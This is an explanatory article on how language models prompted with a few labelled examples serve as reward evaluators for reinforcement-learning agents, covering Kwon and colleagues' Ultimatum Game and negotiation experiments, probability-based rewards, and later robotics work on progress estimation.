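# How few-shot examples steer a language model that rewards a reinforcement-learning agent

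## How can a language model with a few examples in its prompt reward a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries something, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programmers have usually written the scoring rule by hand, for instance as code that counts points in a game. In the 2020s some researchers began to give the scoring to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In the version described here, a user writes a prompt containing a few labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, and the language model uses them to score each new attempt.

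Kwon, Xie and colleagues proposed this method in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) and tried it on small games and a bargaining task. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports experiments on much newer systems, in which a model with five graded examples in its prompt rewards another language model.

### Agents, policies and rewards

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes its situation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a *reward*, which is a single number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) models the environment with two functions, one for the next situation and one for the reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. An *episode*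 is one complete run through the task.

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, give the standard form, in which the agent maximises the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

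Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is worth just as much as it would be now.

The user expresses their wishes through the reward, but many wishes are hard to write as code. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a "versatile" negotiator, which most people would recognise but few could define with a formula. The older alternative is to fit a reward function to labelled data, but this takes many labels, and a user with different wishes needs a new set.

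*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the *ground truth* reward, which would define the intended goal exactly, from the *proxy* reward that developers use in its place. Developers who train on a proxy assume that raising it will also raise the ground truth reward. A language model with a few examples in its prompt is one such proxy, and in this role it is called the *evaluator*.

### Learning from a prompt

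A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Kwon and colleagues set the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time.

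Training sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. A user can change the model's answers without changing the weights by changing the prompt. If the prompt contains several questions with their answers, the model becomes more likely to answer the next question in the same pattern. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. A *few-shot* prompt contains a handful of examples, and a *zero-shot* prompt contains none.

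Kwon and colleagues did not change their evaluator's weights. This distinguishes their method from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common technique for training chatbots, in which developers adjust a reward model's weights using large numbers of human judgements. The evaluator was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that is now several generations old.

### The Ultimatum Game

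The simplest task in the study is a game from behavioural economics. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Each episode consists of one offer and one decision.

According to *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024), human responders often turn down low offers to punish an unfair split, though a responder who cared only about money should accept anything above zero. Proposers expect this and offer more than the minimum. People differ on which offers they find insulting, and few could state their threshold as a percentage. But they could easily sort a few offers into acceptable and unacceptable, so the game is a natural test for rewards specified by example.

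As a made-up example, suppose the sum is \$10 and a user wants an agent to play the responder. The user's true rule is to reject any offer under \$3 and accept all others, but the prompt doesn't state it. The user labels four past episodes.

| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | Responder's action | Desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$9 | \$1 | rejects | yes |
| \$5 | \$5 | rejects | no |
| \$8 | \$2 | accepts | no |
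| \$6 | \$4 | accepts | yes |

The label is a judgment of the responder's action, given the offer. The "no" in the second row means the responder should have taken the \$5. Together, the four rows place the user's cut-off somewhere between \$2 and \$4, but they do not establish that it is \$3, so an evaluator has to judge offers between those amounts in some other way.

### The training loop

Kwon and colleagues assemble the evaluator's prompt from four pieces of text. In the invented case they would be:

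1. a description of the task, here the rules of the game and the \$10 at stake;
2. the user's examples, here the four rows above written out as sentences;
3. an account of the episode that the agent has just finished, for instance that the proposer offered \$2.50 and the responder rejected it;
4. a question, here whether that outcome is desirable.

Two small hand-written programs connect the evaluator to the agent. The agent's world consists of numbers, so a parser $f$ turns its situation and action into the sentence that forms the third piece. A second parser, $g$, searches the evaluator's reply for "Yes" or "No" and converts it to 1 or 0. In the rare case where the reply contained neither, the researchers skipped the episode. If $\rho_1$ to $\rho_4$ stand for the four pieces, the reward is

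$$r = g\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\rho_1 \rho_2 \rho_3 \rho_4)\big), \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}.$$

In each training cycle, the agent plays an episode, $f$ converts the episode to text, the evaluator replies to the full prompt, and $g$ converts the reply into a reward. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then use the reward to update the agent. For the Ultimatum Game, the researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will bring, for 10,000 steps.

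Only the third piece changes from one episode to the next. The user writes the examples once, before training starts, and they stay in the prompt throughout. A few labels therefore yield thousands of rewards, but any peculiarity in those labels affects every reward, and more training will not average it out.

In the real experiment, however, the researchers reduced the number of queries by sending 50 splits to the model in a batch, storing the replies, and using them as the reward signal. This works because the game has only one decision and two possible actions. It would not work in their bargaining task, where an agent can produce a negotiation that nobody has written down in advance, so there they queried the model during training.

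The other difference is in the wording of the prompt. The Ultimatum Game prompt that Kwon and colleagues reproduce contains ten labelled splits, each with a definition of a desirable outcome as "one where P2 punishes P1's selfish behavior", where P2 is the responder. The prompt never states the cut-off, so Kwon and colleagues are right in that respect to stress that it never mentions the user's true objective. But the definition already supplies the general idea of punishing selfishness, so the ten labels had less to convey than they might seem to. The invented case leaves out the definition, so its four examples have to convey that idea too.

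### Reading a reward from the answer

The crudest way to get a reward from a language model is to parse its reply for "Yes". The model computes probabilities for "Yes" and "No" before it writes its reply, and a developer with access to them can use them directly to set the reward.

They need one adjustment. Some of the probability always goes to tokens that are not valid answers, such as the "It" that might begin a longer sentence. Dividing by the total for the allowed answers removes that remainder:

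$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The *option probability* of an answer is its probability divided by the sum of the probabilities of all allowed answers. If the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.54 to "Yes" and 0.36 to "No" after the rejected \$2.50 offer, the option probability of "Yes" is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60.

The same information can also go on a different scale, the *log-odds*:

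$$\ln\frac{p(\text{yes})}{1 - p(\text{yes})} = \ln P(\text{Yes}) - \ln P(\text{No})$$

Log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when "yes" is more likely and negative when "no" is. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and separate influences on a judgement add up on it. The same increase of 1 in log-odds raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.73 when the evaluator is evenly balanced, but only from 0.99 to 0.996 when it already strongly favours "yes".

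Here is how the readings compare for four episodes in which the responder rejects the offer.

| Offer rejected | User's own verdict | Option probability of "yes" | Log-odds | Parsed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$0.50 | yes | 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 |
| \$2.50 | yes | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 |
| \$3.20 | no | 0.51 | 0.04 | 1 |
| \$4.50 | no | 0.08 | −2.44 | 0 |

The parsed reward is the same whether the option probability is 0.51 or 0.99. The third row is an error by the user's rule, and its option probability is close to 0.5, but the agent receives the same reward of 1 as in the clearest case in the table.

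What this costs depends on the other action. The evaluator judges accepting and rejecting in separate prompts, and nothing forces the two verdicts to be consistent. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when the responder *accepts* \$3.20. Parsed rewards are then 1 for accepting and 1 for rejecting, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Option probabilities give 0.70 against 0.51, and the agent learns to accept, as the user wants. (Sampling the replies at random at temperature 1 instead of taking the most probable one would recover the same difference on average, at the price of a noisier reward and many more queries.)

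Kwon and colleagues list the binary reward as a limitation of their method and suggest that future work explore the likelihoods of individual words. Later robotics research shows that such likelihoods can help, though its evaluators take videos as input and have no labelled examples in the prompt.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to decide whether a robot arm had finished its task. They checked its direct yes/no answers against human labels on 40 recordings. The model labelled 8 of the 18 failures as successes. The researchers then counted a recording as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, and false successes dropped substantially. The final reward was still 0 or 1, but the probability let them choose the threshold for success.

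*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous reward, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to "True" after a statement that the video shows a robot completing a given task. On 150 successful episodes, the average reward was −1.68 with the correct task description and −5.04 with a description of some other task, equivalent to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. A parser that required a probability above one half would score both as 0, and this large difference would be lost. To separate successes from failures, Chen and colleagues also used the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

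These readings have their own weakness in that they depend on details that would not affect a parser. Chen and colleagues found that their reward was sensitive to the choice of answer word and to the formatting that chat interfaces add around a prompt.

A different approach gives up on scoring single behaviours. The evaluator reads two and names the better one, or calls a tie. Klissarov and colleagues collect many such preferences and train a separate reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring behaviour $a$ to behaviour $b$ is

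$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

The log-odds of the preference are then just $r(a) - r(b)$. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, since only differences count.

In their comparison, which covered web tasks, the word puzzle Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot arms, preferences were the only source of reward that worked in every domain. Asking the model to write a number did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse on NetHack. These results favour preferences, but they are limited evidence about few-shot prompting, because the prompts for these rewards contained no worked examples. A few-shot version would need labelled pairs as examples, which take up more of the prompt than single behaviours do.

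### One reward per episode or one per step

An episode of the Ultimatum Game has a single step, so judging the episode is the same as judging the step, and the discount factor has no effect. In longer tasks, researchers must choose whether the evaluator judges each step or the whole episode. In the bargaining task that Kwon and colleagues used, two players called Alice and Bob divide books, hats and balls over as many as 100 steps, and the evaluator judges Alice's style once, after reading the finished negotiation.

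A single reward at the end of an episode doesn't show which step earned it. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that when language models are trained on step-by-step reasoning in this way, every step gets equal credit, whether it was right or wrong. The agent has to work out from many episodes which steps were useful.

A reward at each step, often called a process reward, shortens that search. Klissarov and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The language model compared observations from anywhere in an episode, not only final ones, and the resulting reward model rewarded picking up the key and opening the door. An agent trained with this reward model reached a high success rate in far fewer steps than an agent whose only reward was a 1 at the goal.

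Option probabilities suit this use well because a single step is seldom clearly right or wrong. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose steps towards solving a problem, asked the same model "Is this reasoning step correct?", and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward for the step. Their prompt for logic puzzles included a few labelled examples, which makes the set-up similar to a few-shot evaluator. However, the rewards guided a search through possible solutions rather than training an agent, and they helped only modestly on their own. In a test with block-stacking plans, using the "Yes" probability as the only reward gave a success rate of 14%, compared with 2% with no reward and 46% with a reward based on the probability the model assigned to each action.

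The choice between probabilities and log-odds as the reward matters once rewards add up over several steps. In a one-step game, both put the possible actions in the same order, so an agent that picks the best-rewarded action behaves the same under either. Over two steps, the rankings can differ. Suppose the steps of one episode get option probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30, those of another get 0.70 and 0.70, and the discount factor is 1. The probabilities sum to 1.29 and 1.40, which favours the second episode. The log-odds sum to 3.75 and 1.69, which favours the first, because log-odds rise steeply as the probability approaches 1. An agent trained on log-odds may therefore learn to produce one step that the evaluator scores as near-certain and neglect the others.

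Rewarding each step also gives the evaluator more influence. Over a 100-step negotiation, the agent would receive up to 100 verdicts instead of one, all based on the same few examples. Those examples would have to show good and bad single moves rather than whole negotiations.

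## Have a few examples been enough to train agents to do what a user wants?

A few examples have been enough in two small tasks. Kwon and colleagues trained agents on few-shot rewards in the Ultimatum Game and a bargaining game, and most of the trained agents' behaviour met the intended objective. The rewards came from the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, which is weak by current standards. These experiments are the first direct evidence for the method, but they show less about the effect of the examples than the headline averages suggest. Researchers who later trained agents on a language model's judgements often left out the examples. Where examples were used again, it was mainly in robotics, as videos.

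Kwon and colleagues tested the method with invented users so that they would know what each user wanted. They wrote each objective as an exact rule, kept the rule out of the prompt, and used it for two measurements. *Labelling accuracy* is the share of the evaluator's rewards that match the true reward. *Agent accuracy* is the share of the trained agent's behaviour that meets the true objective. For comparison, they trained a small neural network from scratch on the same examples and used its predictions as the reward. They also trained agents on the true reward.

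| Task | Measure | Few-shot evaluator | Small supervised network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | labelling accuracy | 0.91 | 0.67 | – |
| Ultimatum Game | agent accuracy | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | labelling accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 | – |
| Negotiation | agent accuracy | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

Each figure is an average over several objectives and three random seeds, meaning three repetitions from different random starting points.

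### Ten splits, or one split with an explanation

The Ultimatum Game had five invented users. Two reject any offer below a fixed percentage of the money, 30% for one and 60% for the other. Two reject unfair offers below a fixed amount, \$10 for one and \$100 for the other. The fifth rejects everything except an exactly equal split. That rule was trivial for both the evaluator and the small network, which got every case right.

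Kwon and colleagues randomly generated ten splits and labelled the responder's action in each "yes" or "no". In another version of the prompt, they used only one of the ten, followed by a short explanation of its label. They tested the evaluator on 50 other random splits.

With ten splits, the small network did about as well as GPT-3. This isn't surprising, because the network only had to find one cut-off on a line, and ten labelled points are usually enough to locate it fairly well. The gap between 0.91 and 0.67 in the table therefore presumably comes from the version with one example, where only GPT-3 stayed accurate.

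In that version, only GPT-3 had the explanation, because the network took only numbers as input. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation and kept the single labelled split, labelling accuracy fell by about 32 points on average and agent accuracy by about 29. If GPT-3 scored around 0.91 with the explanation, it scored around 0.6 without it, which is no better than the network.

A single example without an explanation does little here because it is consistent with many different limits. Suppose the example offers the responder 20%, the responder rejects it, and the label is "yes". That label is right both for a user whose limit is 30% and for one whose limit is 60%, but those users disagree about an offer of 45%. Without a sentence of explanation to narrow the possible limits, the evaluator can only guess. The single-example result therefore mostly shows that a language model can use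 a written reason. This helps someone who would rather write a sentence than label ten cases, but it is weak evidence about what an example can do alone.

The description of the game mattered much less. Without it, labelling accuracy dropped by about 4 points in the version with ten splits and rose by about 8 in the version with one explained split. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the description had no clear effect.

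Agent accuracy closely followed labelling accuracy, since an agent can easily learn the rewarded behaviour in a game with one decision and two actions.

### Negotiating in a style

The bargaining task, called DealOrNoDeal, is harder. Alice and Bob divide books, hats and balls, and each item may be worth a different number of points to each of them. Neither player sees the other's values. They can propose a division, insist on one, agree, disagree or end the talks. If their final choices don't match, both score zero.

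Alice is the agent, and starts as a network that has learned from records of people negotiating. Reinforcement learning then adjusts this network while Bob stays fixed. The invented users want Alice to negotiate in one of four styles, for which Kwon and colleagues wrote these rules:

- *Versatile*: Alice never makes the same proposal twice.
- *Stubborn*: Alice keeps making the same proposal.
- *Competitive*: Alice ends up with more points than Bob.
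- *Push-over*: Alice ends up with fewer points than Bob.

The prompt contained three complete negotiations, each followed by a question about whether Alice had negotiated in the style, a "yes" or "no" answer, and a short explanation. The researchers took the negotiations from an agent trained on the game's ordinary points and made sure that the three answers were never all the same.

Replacing the true reward with a language model given three explained examples lowered the agents' average accuracy by only about four points, from 0.84 to 0.80. Agents trained on the true reward also fell short of 1.00, because reinforcement learning can fail even when the reward is correct. For instance, agents trained on the true competitive reward broke off more negotiations, which left Alice and Bob with zero points each, so Alice hadn't beaten Bob.

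Kwon and colleagues also measured differences between the trained agents without using the evaluator. The competitive Alice finished 2.9 points ahead of Bob on average, and the push-over finished about 3 points behind. Within a negotiation, 99% of the versatile agent's moves were unique, compared with 52% of the stubborn agent's. Differences this large are hard to explain if the reward was mostly noise.

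The supervised network trailed GPT-3 by much more than in the Ultimatum Game, except on the versatile style, where it labelled about as accurately. Kwon and colleagues found that it needed hundreds more labelled negotiations in its training data to catch up. Negotiations are complicated, and a network trained from scratch has to learn what a proposal is before it can recognise a stubborn one.

But the evaluator has to be good enough. With GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, labelling accuracy in the negotiations fell by 15 percentage points, to about 0.75. Agent accuracy fell by 49 percentage points, to about 0.31, which is roughly what the supervised network achieved.

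### What these experiments leave open

A programmer could check any of the four styles with a line or two of code, so a user who wanted one of them would not need a language model. The researchers needed such simple rules to measure accuracy, but the method is meant for preferences that nobody can write down. A small pilot study, in which ten people picked their own styles and examples, comes closer to the intended use.

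A harder problem is that the negotiation prompts named the style. "Stubborn" is an ordinary English word, and GPT-3 had learned something about its meaning in training, before it was given any examples. Kwon and colleagues correctly stress that they gave the evaluator no definitions. But they report no run in which the prompt named the style and included no examples, so we can't tell how much the three example negotiations contributed to the 0.90. In a separate set of two-player games, GPT-3 could apply some named ideas, such as equality, without examples. When the researchers varied parts of the stubborn prompt, changing the explanations hurt performance more than changing the negotiations.

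The examples were also better than an ordinary user's might be, because the prompts always contained both labels. Someone in a hurry could easily pick three negotiations they like and none they dislike. The results come from only three seeds, but the gap to the supervised network in the negotiations is so large that more seeds would probably not remove it.

The experiments show that a handful of examples, a name for the style and a few sentences of explanation can together replace a hand-written reward in a small task. Measuring how much the examples contribute requires comparing results with and without them, and later work includes some of these comparisons.

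### Rewards from prompts without examples

Chatbot developers were by then also using language models as judges. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model which of two replies better fitted a written principle. They used the option probabilities as labels, so a close call produced a label near one half, and trained a reward model on these labels. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google also used option probabilities as labels, and tried prompts with different numbers of worked examples. When the model judged summaries, adding examples did not improve its agreement with human raters, and a prompt with eight examples did clearly worse than one with none.

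In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent that plays NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player explores, collects items and fights monsters. On 10% to 20% of its screens, the game prints a short message about what has just happened. The researchers collected these messages from recorded play and showed them in pairs to Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They prompted the model to briefly summarize what it knew about NetHack, analyze the two messages, and then choose the better one or neither.

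From these choices they trained a reward model $r_\phi$ with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then adjusted its output before giving it to the agent:

$$r(m) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is a message, $N(m)$ is how often it has appeared so far in the episode, and $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are constants the researchers chose. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes some of the noise in the model's preferences. Dividing by the count shrinks the reward each time a message repeats, so the agent gains little by triggering the same rewarded event repeatedly.

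An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself. It also killed more monsters and survived longer. On one very hard task, finding a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon, agents trained on both this reward and the game's own reward succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The hand-made adjustment in the formula accounts for some of this success, but the underlying preferences came from Llama 2.

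In their 2024 comparison of reward methods, Klissarov and colleagues used similar prompts in more domains. For NetHack they listed some things to prefer, such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs. For Wordle they explained what the colours of the letters mean, and for the robot arm they asked only whether an image satisfied the task. None of these reward prompts contained worked examples, although the researchers did include them in the prompts that made a language model play the games directly. Agents trained on the resulting rewards scored 89.9 on average, against 86.3 for agents trained on rewards that people had designed, but the robot-arm figure comes from a model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on captions of similar images.

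So examples are often unnecessary, but all these tasks had goals that most people share and that a model could have learned about from its training text. It could have learned from the internet how to do well at NetHack or Wordle, but not that a particular person turns down offers below \$3. The evaluator's *default judgement*, made with no examples in the prompt, is good enough when the user wants what players usually want. We can't tell from these results whether it would be good enough for a user with unusual wishes.

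Two smaller experiments in the 2024 paper cover cases where the model's default judgement isn't enough. In one, Klissarov and colleagues changed the colour code of Wordle, so that the usual knowledge of the game became misleading. The model's preferences then had little to do with good play. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt fixed this, and the reward model once again correlated with the value of a position under near-optimal play. The hints were descriptions of rules, not labelled examples, and the experiment measured only the reward, without training an agent on it.

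The other experiment did train agents. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write a reward function as code for robot-arm tasks seen through a camera. Agents trained on the code succeeded 79% of the time when the prompt contained an expert demonstration and 0% of the time when it didn't. The effect is large, but GPT-4o wrote the program in advance and never judged an episode, as an evaluator would. Code that reads camera images also has to refer to particular visual details that the model can hardly guess.

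### Example videos for robots

Examples came back into use in robotics, where the evaluators are mostly vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A written task such as "fold the dress" describes the end result but not how far along a half-folded dress is, which a video of the task can show.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames from a video of a robot and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages whatever the robot was doing, so the researchers shuffled the frames and marked only the first one. An example in this prompt is another shuffled video, with each frame's position in the original recording given as the correct percentage.

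The method was tested on 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, with two expert recordings of each. The score was the correlation between the frame order implied by the model's percentages and the true order, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. The median score was 0.12 with no example and 0.37 with one example of the same task. The share of recordings with a positive score rose from a little over 60% to 90%. On 13 of the tasks, the average score kept improving as more examples were added, up to five. A video of a person doing the task also helped.

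These scores come from successful recordings, in which time and progress are nearly the same thing. An agent in training fails a lot, so its reward also has to reflect failure. In a separate test on six simulated tasks, the researchers treated a recording as a success if its order score was above 0.5, reasoning that a failed attempt is harder to put back in order. One example raised *precision*, the share of declared successes that were real, from 0.71 to 0.85. *Recall*, the share of real successes that the method found, barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70. For a reward, the gain in precision outweighs the small loss in recall, because an agent can learn to repeat any failure that the evaluator rewards.

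Ma and colleagues also used the percentages, with one example in the prompt, to train real robots from recorded demonstrations. Each recorded action received the weight

$$w_k = e^{\tau (v_{k+1} - v_k)},$$

where $v_k$ is the estimated progress before the action, $v_{k+1}$ is the estimate after it, and $\tau$ sets how strongly progress counts. Actions that seemed to advance the task therefore had more influence on the policy. Over ten trials per task, the weighted policy did better than an unweighted one on four tasks, equally well on one and worse on two. The two bad results came from the tasks with the lowest order scores, 0.09 and 0.19, where the overhead camera could not show progress clearly.

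These results are mixed evidence that the reward works and almost no evidence that the example helps, because the researchers did not train policies on estimates made without an example. The robots also learned from a fixed set of recordings and never explored, so they had no chance to exploit mistakes in the estimates.

Later researchers trained models specifically to use a reference video. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an estimator that takes the robot's current view, the instruction and one demonstration, and returns a progress value between 0 and 1. On eight tasks outside its training data, its estimates correlated at 0.65 with human progress labels, compared with 0.49 for a version without the demonstration. An estimator with a different design that never uses a demonstration reached 0.57 on the same tasks, so the benefit may be smaller than the first comparison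 implies. The robot used VICTR's estimates to choose which piece of a demonstration to follow next, and no agent learned from them as rewards.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, let the user control the scale. They point out that reaching a drawer's handle might count as 20% of the job for one user and 60% for another, and that the instruction "close the drawer" doesn't settle it. In their system the user picks several key frames from one demonstration and gives each a progress value $p_i$. For a new image, the model computes a probability $\pi_i$ for each key frame, and the estimate is the weighted average

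$$\hat p = \sum_i \pi_i\, p_i.$$

If the key frames stand for 0%, 25%, 70% and 100%, and the model puts a probability of 0.3 on the second and 0.7 on the third, the estimate is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 70 = 56.5%. A user who thinks the second frame deserves 50% can change that number, which changes the rewards without retraining. This resembles the labelled splits of the Ultimatum Game, since the labels reflect one person's view of what counts.

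Liu and colleagues tested the system on 1,101 recordings of 90 unfamiliar tasks. About 60% of the recordings showed unsuccessful attempts. Their larger model was off by 9.8 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model not trained specifically for this job, was off by 12.0 points when its prompt contained the same key frames and values. Specialised reward models that had only the written instruction were off by 18.5 to 31.3 points.

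The Astra result shows that a current general-purpose model, given one annotated demonstration in its prompt, can track a robot's progress about as well as a model built for the purpose. We can't tell how much of Astra's lead over the specialised models came from the demonstration, because Astra is also far larger and more capable, and the benchmark results include no run of it without the key frames. Another family of specialised models had the first and last frames of the demonstration and was still off by 21 to 25 points.

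None of this shows what happens when an agent learns by trial and error from such a reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated robot-arm tasks. One evaluator followed the shuffled-frame method of Ma and colleagues, with a demonstration in the prompt and the estimated percentage at the last frame as the reward. Another judged success from the instruction alone. Agents trained with either evaluator solved some of the tasks some of the time, but did much worse than agents trained on the true reward, whose success rates peaked at about 60% to 80%. The two evaluators used models of different sizes, because the smaller one struggled with the longer prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a demonstration. It does show that a demonstration in the prompt was not enough to make the reward reliable.

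Gumbsch and colleagues got much further by using the demonstrations differently. They kept them out of the evaluator's prompt and used them to improve the instruction in it:

1. They cut each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and stop at successive moments. A person's labels mark at which moments the task is complete, so even a successful demonstration yields many examples of "not yet".
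2. The evaluator judges the clips using the current instruction.
3. Another model looks at a demonstration and some of the evaluator's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction.
4. If the new instruction scores better on the clips, it replaces the old one. The process runs for 100 rounds.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the evaluator correctly rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts, so avoiding false rewards matters far more than catching every success. In a can-moving task, the new instruction reduced the share of unfinished clips that the evaluator rewarded from 26% to zero, but raised the share of finished clips that it missed from zero to 31%. These figures come from the same three demonstrations that shaped the instruction, so they probably overstate how well it works.

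The agents still benefited from the rewritten instructions, which raised success rates in the simulated tasks by up to 40%. On one task, the agents came close to those trained on the true reward. The researchers also trained a real robot to put a lid on a pot, using ten demonstrations to rewrite the instruction. The robot did about as well as it did with a hand-made success check, and after about 100 episodes its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

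Most of the new instructions spelled out visible details, such as that the nut is a grey circular object or that the mug must be fully under the coffee machine. But one described a blue stick as red, apparently because the evaluator misidentified its colour when the gripper was next to it. A person would never have written that, but it worked because it matched the colour the evaluator detected.

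## What does the evaluator learn from an example, and what does it fill in itself?

A labelled example shows the evaluator the answer format and the allowed answers. Whether the evaluator also learns the user's rule depends on the model and the example. A few labels nearly always fit several rules, so the evaluator uses its default judgement to choose between them, and the reward doesn't show that this has happened. Most of the evidence for this comes from text classification, image recognition and grading by language models, rather than from experiments that trained an agent.

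### Examples with random labels

An example from the Ultimatum Game might describe a proposer who keeps \$9 and a responder who rejects \$1, followed by the label "yes". The layout shows the evaluator that a one-word verdict follows a description. The label, together with a "no" elsewhere in the prompt, shows the allowed answers, and the description shows what kind of case to expect. Only the pairing of the description with the label gives information about the user's rule.

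In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested different aspects of the examples separately by corrupting one at a time. They ran six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in the prompt.

| Change to the examples | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| Draw each label at random from the allowed answers | 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels |
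| Use random English words as labels | a further 5 to 16 points lower when the model predicts the label directly |
| Keep random labels, but replace the inputs with unrelated sentences | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups than with relevant inputs |
| Remove the labels, or remove the inputs | about as bad as no examples, or worse |

The first row was the surprising result. If the models had been working out the rule from the labels, random labels should have reduced them to guessing, but scores fell by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The rule must have come from somewhere else, probably training. On this reading, examples help a model find a task it can already do, such as telling a good review from a bad one, rather than teach it a new rule.

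Some results were far from the average, and one model lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. More importantly for rewards, these were all established benchmarks whose rules a model could have learned from its training text, unlike one person's cut-off for an insulting offer.

Kwon and colleagues' result fits badly with the idea that labels don't matter. They used the same ten splits for the user who rejects offers below 30% and the user who rejects offers below 60%, so the two prompts differed only in their labels. An evaluator that ignored the labels would have judged offers the same way for both users, and been wrong for one of them on every offer between 30% and 60%. GPT-3 did well with ten splits, so it must have used the labels.

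Larger models make more use of the labels in the examples. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) replaced meaningful labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". A model can't guess from training which reviews are "foo", so it has to learn the pairing from the prompt. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, OpenAI's code-davinci-001 was near chance and its successor, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%. The larger models could also follow flipped labels to some extent. The result with random labels is therefore best read as a finding about familiar tasks and the models of 2022. Current evaluators can presumably learn a new pairing.

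When a model does have to infer the rule, wrong labels hurt its performance. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses tasks such as working out from examples that a hidden operation is addition. With one corrupted example in the prompt, models can fail to settle on the correct operation.

Recognising a known task and learning a new one may depend on different parts of the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes them to different attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. For grading, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) hypothesises that one part of the model evaluates a text and a separate part turns the evaluation into the requested format. If so, an example could change the form of the evaluator's answers without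 changing its evaluations.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Even an evaluator that learns perfectly from labels can only learn what the labels contain. In the invented game with \$10 at stake, "reject below \$3" and "reject below 30%" were the same rule, but they differ once the sum varies. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, one user had a limit of 30% and another had a limit of \$10. Here are four made-up splits that fit both limits.

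| Sum | Responder is offered | Share | Responder's action | Desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$20 | \$2 | 10% | rejects | yes |
| \$40 | \$20 | 50% | accepts | yes |
| \$30 | \$6 | 20% | accepts | no |
| \$50 | \$20 | 40% | rejects | no |

Both "reject below 30%" and "reject below \$10" fit all four labels. So does any percentage limit above 20% and up to 40%, and any fixed limit above \$6 and up to \$20.

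Suppose the agent is offered \$20 out of \$100 and rejects it. The first user would approve because the offer is only 20% of the sum, but the second would not, because \$20 is twice their minimum. The prompt contains no information that could show which user's standard to apply, yet the evaluator still returns a 1 or a 0, and it will reward every similar episode in the same way.

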